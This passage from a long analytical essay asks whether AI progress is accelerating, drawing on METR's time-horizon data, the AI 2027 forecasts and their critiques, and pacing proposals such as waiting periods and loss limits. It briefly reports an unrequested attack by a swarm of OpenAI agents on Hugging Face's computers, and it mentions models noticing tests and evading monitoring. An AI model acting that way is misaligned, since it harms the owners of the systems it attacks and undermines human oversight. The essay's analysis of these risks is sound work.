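| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 16 |

The second step is the most fragile. Cotra's range of four to nine assumes that labour has an exponent of 0.5. An exponent of 0.7 would lower the range to between 2.7 and 4.8, and an exponent of 0.3 would raise it to between 10 and 39. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces compute and got contradictory answers, so the data don't favour any of these exponents.

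The third step can easily give much more than ten. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency would normally triple each year, that returns to research (r) are 1, and that staff and chips keep growing as before. Within six months, AI's speed-up of researchers would have to rise from 4 to 12 if AI doubled that pace, or from 9 to 81 if AI tripled it. Nobody at Anthropic reports anything like 81, so if the acceleration has lasted six months, at least one of these assumptions must be too pessimistic.

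Cotra finds support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. That is close to her figure, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR expects speed to overstate value, and it doubts that even the gains in value are as large as reported. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

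Controlled experiments would be better than surveys, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) found in February that many developers refused to join its study because they might have to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would have understated the benefit. METR also couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

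A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible, but the evidence also fits a threefold one. Either way, AI would be contributing much more than it did in early 2025.

### Other readings of the same chart

METR's chart could show a one-time jump as well as a steeper slope, which would make the continuing acceleration smaller than METR's figure of 1.9. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. dprkay redrew the chart and found a good fit if scores jumped with Mythos and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The ratio is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to benefit from it.

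The unreleased models continue along the steeper line, so Mythos can't be explained as a single step up with nothing else changed. As Mowshowitz says, someone who saw only the public models could make that argument.

The jump is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding about training compute, since a larger model should need more compute to train. dprkay suggests that the first Mythos model may have been on the compute trend set by Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. That could be right, but the data needed to check it are not public.

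A simpler explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that large-scale reinforcement learning began producing gains later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. OpenAI's progress sped up similarly in 2024, and nobody attributed that to coding agents because they weren't yet good enough. So a company's growth rate can double without any help from AI.

This is the strongest of the alternatives, and it partly agrees with METR, which also thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. nostalgebraist and METR disagree about why the fast pace has continued. METR attributes this mostly to AI, but its reasons are redacted. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's trend should stay straight from here, as OpenAI's did after its own break.

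Anthropic's employees don't all agree either. According to dprkay, one of the 11 researchers METR quotes called hiring the biggest factor in the acceleration, and another ranked it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, though it's clear from the text that it wasn't AI.

Noise is another possible explanation, because there are few models and their scores have wide margins of error. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old rate. Two increases in a row would be much better evidence for a double exponential than one, but the chart has too few points to distinguish two increases from a single change of slope.

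### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November figures count against METR's conclusion. If AI is doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, it should be having a similar effect at OpenAI, whose models are nearly as good. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents rose about tenfold from July, and the amount of code each person changed rose to about eight times its old level, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

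Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' agents now use up to $23,000 worth of computing a day. If that activity isn't leading to more experiments, much of it may not be speeding up progress.

Grendel1209's argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The supply of chips limits how many experiments OpenAI can run, so AI might help researchers choose better ones or learn more from each. But the same shortage of chips would also hold back further acceleration.

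In September, OpenAI said that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that overall progress probably wouldn't grow as fast as measures such as the amount of code written, because research has many potential bottlenecks. The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up AI research, since it may be mostly a recovery from earlier problems.

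There is even less evidence from Google. Naam gives a 9-minute time horizon for the company's agents, but this measures what they can do without help, so it is weak evidence of how much faster people work with them. So far, Anthropic is the only company for which outsiders have estimated how much AI has sped up overall progress.

### Will the rate double again?

The one measured doubling of AECI's growth rate fits two forecasts equally well. If the doubling was a trend break, AECI will keep rising by about 29 points a year. If the rate instead doubles every year, AECI will rise by about 58 points in the year to October 2027.

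*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That removes one reason to expect the pace to level off, but METR isn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even without a bottleneck, AI's help may not be growing fast enough to keep increasing the pace.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. Better models have to provide more research labour, more labour has to add to total research effort even if compute doesn't grow faster, and more effort has to produce better models. He thinks METR's findings considerably strengthen the evidence for the first link, because AI seems to have added a lot of labour with only a modest rise in scores.

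They strengthen the second link only slightly. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour alone is almost useless. But chips could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. The third link also looks a little stronger, mainly because some of the acceleration in late 2025 seems to have come from something other than extra effort. Davidson concludes that the loop is now more likely to sustain itself than he had thought, but "it could still go either way".

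Cotra's own figure suggests that the loop is still too weak to sustain the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, if r is 1, each extra ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. If an AECI point is worth the same as an ECI point, and AI's whole tenfold speed-up of researchers arrived during the last 29 points, that is about 8% more labour per point. It is about 4% more research per point if labour counts for only half of research output, as Cotra assumes.

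As with Naam's estimate of the loop's strength, the recent effect could be stronger than this average. For example, if labour productivity rose from four to ten times its old level over the last five points, the gain per point was about 20% in labour and just under 10% in research. That would be enough if r were 1.6, but not if r were 1.

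## What do forecasts assume about future doubling times, and how have they done?

Forecasts with ever-shorter doubling times haven't predicted 2026 better than forecasts with a short, constant doubling time. The best-known forecast with shrinking doubling times is the model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In the model, there was a nearly even chance that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. That curve implies a 50% time horizon of about 61 hours in November 2026. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies 25 hours, which is closer to METR's measurements of up to 27 hours.

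### The curve behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will build a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast and much more cheaply. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's seven-month trend and faster recent trends.

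Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, all of them together take ten times as long as the first. A first doubling of seven months gives 70 months in total, and one of 4.5 months gives 45, which ends in December 2028. With t in months since March 2025, the time horizon is

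H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is hyperbolic growth, not double exponential growth. The formula gives infinity at month 45 and nonsense afterwards.

The model uses the curve only until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at ten years. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold takes about ten doublings, or 45 months if the doubling time stays constant and 29 months if it shrinks. Reaching Lifland's takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months at a constant doubling time and 37 months at a shrinking one. All three curves also include a speedup from AI helping with research, so even the "exponential" curve accelerates.

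### Why doublings might get shorter

Kwa and colleagues pointed out that people have no fixed maximum task length, so an AI that outperformed experts at every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such an AI arrived.

This argument doesn't establish when growth would stop being exponential, and that could happen only shortly before the end. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that such a late change is conceivable but expects the change to show earlier.

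The horizon might also stay finite, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats people, and success could keep falling as tasks get longer. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replies with a thought experiment about programmers sped up 100-fold, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. This works if the programmers can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easier for code with good tests than for a vague project.

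Another argument is that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge. Very long tasks depend more on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which are skills that apply over and over. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AI has already reached this stage on easy-to-check software tasks, because it can keep finding and fixing its own errors.

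In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra writes that most projects that take many months seem to her like bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them among many copies of itself. She doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

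The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disagrees, arguing that an amateur can do a week-long job by following tutorials but a year-long job takes years of experience, and that AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

Nobody has measured how much easier each doubling gets. Lifland's rough estimates imply that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. If he is right, a constant 10% is too aggressive at first and too cautious later. Most of the upward bend in the trend would also still be to come, because METR's longest measured horizon is less than one working week.

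Both arguments are about how human working time relates to AI ability, so they could hold even if AI research never sped up. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, while time horizons grow faster and faster. Only the remaining reason, that AI will speed up research, is about the pace of progress.

### The critique and the replies

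titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. AI that could only do tasks of a nanosecond would still get there by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project answers that a much lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, because how easily AI improves depends on how capable it already is. That is a reasonable answer, but the date is still very sensitive to two uncertain numbers.

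| Each doubling is shorter by | First doubling 4.5 months | First doubling 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | September 2032 | November 2036 |
| 8% | November 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 10% | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| 15% | September 2027 | Early 2029 |

The original model fixed the reduction at 10% and allowed for no uncertainty in it, though Lifland later changed this.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in early 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug, and fixing it moved the forecast back by nine months.

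A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* curve did not come from the forecasting model. Lifland confirmed that the graph was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The mismatch between the graph and the model was a serious flaw because people were checking new AI models against the graph to see whether the forecast was on track.

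titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit the data and says it relies more on the conceptual arguments. It now thinks it should have given shrinking doubling times more than a 45% chance.

With all the corrections, including some from another critic and from the group itself, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group defends publishing the model by arguing that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is fair, but a model with such weak empirical support can't justify much more confidence in the intuitions behind it.

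### What the later model changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) links doublings to growth in effective compute instead of calendar time. In Lifland's median case, each doubling takes 8% less of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, than the one before. Doubling times can still lengthen if companies add compute more slowly.

With median settings, the new model gave December 2031 for a superhuman coder. The old model had given January 2027 with shrinking doubling times and September 2028 without them. About two years of the five-year delay came from assuming less help from AI before it could fully automate coding, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns to research. The need for compute to run experiments and slower growth in compute and staff each added about a year.

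Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, also ran the new model with different assumptions about doubling times. With a shrinking doubling time, the forecast date for AI fully automating coding was about 2029. With a constant doubling time, it was 2034, or 2030 if the doubling time stayed at its recent value of about four months. A constant doubling time that short therefore gave nearly the same date as a shrinking one.

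Kokotajlo thought at the time that progress would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. But new data soon led him to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their median dates for fully automated coding moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland.

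### The update of November 10, 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company that had such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Less than three months earlier, the earliest forecast among them was Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

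They call METR's assessment of Anthropic "the single biggest source" of the change, and calculate from it that AI makes progress at the company 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

They then kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 estimate. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The weakness of this method is that it treats an uncertain estimate as exact. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, so error in the estimate may explain part of its disagreement with the model.

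The update also draws on two extrapolations that don't use METR's figure. Extending the trend in workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate gives late 2027. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Anthropic's figures describe a single company.

The forecasts with short timelines don't depend on doubling times getting shorter either. One of the simplest methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line and still gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A one-time speedup would be enough for this forecast to come true.

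In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that forecasts should have moved earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027. He also argues that much of the evidence was available months before, so forecasters who changed their minds in November were partly catching up.

### Forecasts against outcomes

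The curves in the table start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025 and run to November 2026. The table omits the extra speed-up from AI research in the *AI 2027* model, which would raise that model's figure. The model forecast 80% horizons, but the same growth applies to 50% horizons if success falls with task length in the same way for every AI model.

| Assumption | 50% time horizon in November 2026 |
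|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 8 hours |
| First doubling 7 months, each later one 10% shorter | 10 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 25 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter (*AI 2027*) | 61 hours |
| Doubling every 104 days, the 2024 pace | 70 hours |
| Measured by METR | Up to 27 hours |

The forecast that assumed a doubling every seven months was too low by a factor of more than three, though it was more accurate than the logistic curve. Shortening each successive doubling time barely improved the forecast when the first doubling took seven months. Accuracy depended more on the initial doubling time than on the shape of the curve.

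In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised that estimate because progress might have sped up. Her forecast was close to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

She had abandoned her January forecast by then. After a noisy measurement put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She also thought that time horizons might be about to grow faster than exponentially. On METR's measurements, the January forecast was much better than the revised one, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had changed its tasks in between.

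Most other forecasters were too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, as did Todd. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

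*AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated progress on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. For example, the predicted score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

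Time horizons did better, growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates. They grew only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph that people had seen. Even the 1.04 ratio is weak evidence about the shape of the curve, because over the first year a constant 4.5-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 6.3 and the shrinking one by 7.7, a difference too small for METR to detect.

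By late 2026 the curve looked too high. Naam calculates that it was 111 times the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks, and 114 times Google's. Much of that gap comes from the difference between benchmarks and real work, but the curve was also about three times Naam's benchmark-based estimates for the same companies' models.

None of this rules out shrinking doubling times. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the 3.5-month average that the *AI 2027* curve implies for the period, although a constant 3.6 months fits just as well. If the curve's first doubling had taken 5.3 months instead of 4.5, with each later one still 10% shorter, it would have given 27 hours in November 2026, the same as a constant doubling time of 4.4 months. For November 2027, the constant doubling time gives about 180 hours and the shrinking one almost 600.

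## How does the claim affect the urgency of policy?

The case for acting soon on AI depends much more on how fast AI is improving now than on whether progress is double exponential. Suppose a government wants rules in place before AI can do a year of skilled work on its own. If METR's time horizon were still doubling every seven months, as it used to, the government would have 43 months from November 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the government has about 22 months, or about 17 if the growth rate also doubles every two years.

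### From speed to urgency

The argument usually has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability grows faster and faster.
2. Governments take about as long to respond as they always have.
3. More capable AI can do more harm.
4. Rules therefore have to come before the harm is visible, because by the time governments react to it, AI will be able to do much worse.

Only the first premise mentions acceleration, and the conclusion does not depend on it. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and enforce. In that time, time horizons would grow about 11-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 100-fold with a 3.6-month doubling time. Growth is ordinary exponential in both cases, and in both, a law designed for today's AI would take effect when AI could complete much longer tasks.

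The strict claim, that progress is double exponential, adds to the case for urgency because each delay would be worse than the last. If the growth rate doubles every two years, time horizons grow about 800-fold in the first two years and about 600,000-fold in the next two. Governments that only just coped in the first period couldn't expect to cope in the second by acting at the same speed.

The premise about governments is the least secure, because institutions can move quickly when they are alarmed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. But after Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, Anthropic had begun doing so by the end of November, and a White House accord had recommended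 similar steps to the industry. These were voluntary commitments, though, which are much quicker to make than laws.

Harm doesn't grow in proportion to time horizons. An AI system that can do tasks 100 times as long isn't necessarily 100 times as dangerous, and some dangers may appear suddenly once a system is capable enough to cause them.

### The argument in public debate

The Center for Humane Technology says that "The AI Dilemma", the 2023 talk that popularised the phrase "double exponential", led to briefings for governors and their offices. The Center describes its role as identifying "emerging challenges before they become crises", which matches the conclusion of the argument above.

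By 2026, people making the argument could point to measurements. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from February, describes how METR's chart had spread through the technology industry, where many people compared the situation to the COVID pandemic, when small increases suddenly became enormous ones. The comparison supports early action but not the claim of double exponential growth, because cases early in the pandemic doubled at a roughly steady rate. Even at that rate, governments that waited until hospitals were full acted too late.

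Other claims mention acceleration but don't rely on it for their forecasts. mguhlin's blog post *MyNotes:Doubling Growth ai* quotes a claim that leading models have doubled in capability roughly every four months since 2024, and that the pace is still increasing. According to the quotation, even without further acceleration, the top models at the time of the 2028 election will be 250 times as capable as today's. This alarming figure assumes only ordinary exponential growth, with eight doublings in 32 months. If the growth rate itself doubled every two years, the models would be about 9,000 times as capable by then.

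How urgent policy seems also depends on the unit used to measure progress. Over 32 months, time horizons could well become 250 times as long, while scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 44 points at their pace since 2024. Both figures describe the same progress, but only the 250-fold increase seems to call for emergency action.

AI companies make the argument too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the doubling time of time horizons has fallen from seven months to four, and warns that AI able to develop its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Quartz summed up Amodei's January 2026 essay as "Power scales faster than institutions do", but added that the essay also reads as a positioning statement. Anthropic sells the technology Amodei warns about, so his warnings deserve checking against outside measurements. METR's measurements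 mostly support what he says about the speed of progress.

### How much time does each curve leave?

The lead time is the number of doublings still to come multiplied by how long each one takes. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times as long, so reaching it would take about 6.2 doublings. The table gives the months from November 2026 until AI reaches three horizons.

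| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Starting at 3.6 months, growth rate doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 43 | 22 | 17 |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 81 | 42 | 27 |

Using the current doubling time instead of the old one brings forward the forecast date for AI completing tasks that take a person a working year by 21 months. Assuming further acceleration brings it forward by only five more, to 17 months from now. A hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, also gives 17 months. The shape of the curve matters more for longer tasks because the forecasts have more time to diverge, but even for tasks that take a 40-year career, it matters less than the current rate.

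Whether a policy arrives in time therefore rarely depends on the shape of the curve. A rule that takes one year to introduce would be in place before AI reaches the working-year horizon on every curve in the table. A rule that takes three years would be late on both of the faster curves. Only a rule that takes between 17 and 22 months would be in time on the steady curve and late on the double exponential.

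The choice between test results and real work makes a bigger difference. On OpenAI's research tasks, agents working without help had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, and it had been doubling about every five months. At that pace, they would take 49 months to reach 2,000 hours, more than twice as long as on METR's tests. If the growth rate itself doubled every two years, they would take 31 months. The difference is a year and a half because the agents have so much further to go. The double-exponential claim therefore matters more to someone who thinks AI must be good at messy, real projects to be dangerous than to someone worried about well-defined tasks such as breaking into computers.

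### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

One company has written acceleration into its safety rules. In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, keeps a threshold of this kind. As Cotra describes it, it has two conditions:

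- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI that automates research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

A single doubling of the pace is enough to cross the threshold, even if the pace then stays constant, so a double exponential isn't required. This is sensible because a single doubling already halves the time available to prepare.

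But growth rates are hard to measure quickly. METR needed about a year of models to estimate that Anthropic's pace had risen 1.9-fold, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, on both sides of the threshold. If the pace were doubling every year, it would be about 40% higher at the end of the year than its average over the year, so the measurement would already be out of date. The words "or expects" let Anthropic act earlier on a forecast, but Anthropic would make that forecast itself and has an interest in the answer.

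If capabilities arrive twice as fast, society has half the time to prepare, whether the cause is AI or extra chips. The condition about causes is useful because the cause affects how long the speed-up might last. A speed-up that comes from AI may lead to further speed-ups, while one that comes from extra chips will last only as long as companies can keep buying them.

### Amodei's call to slow down

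In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

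The incident would be a reason for caution however fast AI was improving, because it involved AI at its present level. His estimate of the time remaining depends on the pace, though. At a steady 3.6-month doubling time, horizons grow threefold in six months and tenfold in 12. On a double exponential, they would grow about 16-fold in 12 months. That difference is too small to change whether his worry is reasonable.

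His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He says he didn't support a slowdown in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His reasoning usefully corrects the argument from speed, which on its own implies that acting earlier is always better.

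*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future ones.

A waiting period acts on the mechanism that could produce a double exponential by setting a minimum length for each round of improvement. This rules out hyperbolic growth and would also slow any acceleration. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months and raises the growth rate by 20%, so the rate doubles about every two years. If the wait stretched each generation to eight or nine months, the rate would double every two and a half to three years. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep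 using the previous model while they waited.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 shows the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, and says the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

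In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
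| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Both rows assume that companies maintain the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Even the longer wait gains only about as much time as the difference between when a steady exponential and a double exponential reach the working-year horizon.

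Lifland calls the waiting period promising but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

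Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary. If he is right, 17 months and 22 months are both far too short, and the shape of the curve hardly affects his advice. If Amodei is right that one or two extra years would be enough, the five-month difference is a substantial part of the time needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that good practice can make the risks very small, and METR's data can't show whether it can.

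Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, but such research is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, say that a definition has to work even when companies relabel their projects to avoid it and be simple enough for experts to agree on. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Writing a cap doesn't require forecasting AI progress, but progress could still speed up under the cap if researchers learned to do more with each chip.

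### A limit based on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" in November 2026. AI companies would agree on a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measurements, that no model may pass until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects that practice to work less well as loss falls, and he expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

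A limit of this kind adjusts automatically to the pace of progress, because companies reach it sooner if progress speeds up, but they still have to agree on it in time. Cotra, Denain and a colleague calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. At the new rate, OpenAI would take five or six months to enter the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities, compared with about three years at the old rate. Again, the recent speed-up changes the deadline far more than any plausible further acceleration could.

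Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. First, loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Second, companies could change the loss by changing how they train or test a model. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve AI.

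Outside critics found further problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct. In the discussion of that post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised a harder objection, that companies waiting at the limit would keep discovering better algorithms, so progress could leap forward when the limit was lifted or another country stole the discoveries. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar concern.

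Kaplan would instead track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He proposes sharing such data with OpenAI and others. Three measures would be harder to game than one, and the third covers the feedback that matters most for future acceleration. But Kaplan doesn't say at what level anyone would have to stop, and with several measures, companies can argue about which one counts. Mowshowitz considers loss useful despite its flaws, since comparing a company's models with its own earlier ones avoids most of the problems of comparing companies.

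Suspicion about motives complicates all these proposals. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argues that a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. If so, a company may support slowing down for commercial reasons, and its support is weak evidence that it believes progress is accelerating.

### The case for waiting

The best argument against haste is that people adopt technology slowly. Coast FM reported in February that employment figures in Britain and the United States showed little sign of an effect from AI, and that job advertisements for software engineers were rising. An AI system that can do a job doesn't affect the labour market until employers reorganise work around it, and high running costs can delay that further. On this view, governments can watch for effects and respond to problems once they appear.

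Joel Becker of METR replied in the same report that economic statistics lag by some months, while much of the progress was very recent. That is true, but a lag of a few months adds little to the argument for urgency. A better reply is that some dangers don't depend on wide adoption. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that defenders' main problem then became fixing them fast enough. One user with such a model could do great damage. AI companies also use their best models for research before anyone else has them, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't delay self-improvement. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason for patience about jobs, but not about cyberattacks or loss of control.

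Policymakers also risk basing rules on a wrong forecast. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that laws being prepared in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that larger pretraining runs would drive progress. By then, companies were turning to reasoning models instead. A year later, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again, so a legislature that had rewritten its rules around reasoning alone would have been wrong too. This is an argument against laws that assume a particular curve or method, but a much weaker one against rules with conditions that regulators can measure and revise.

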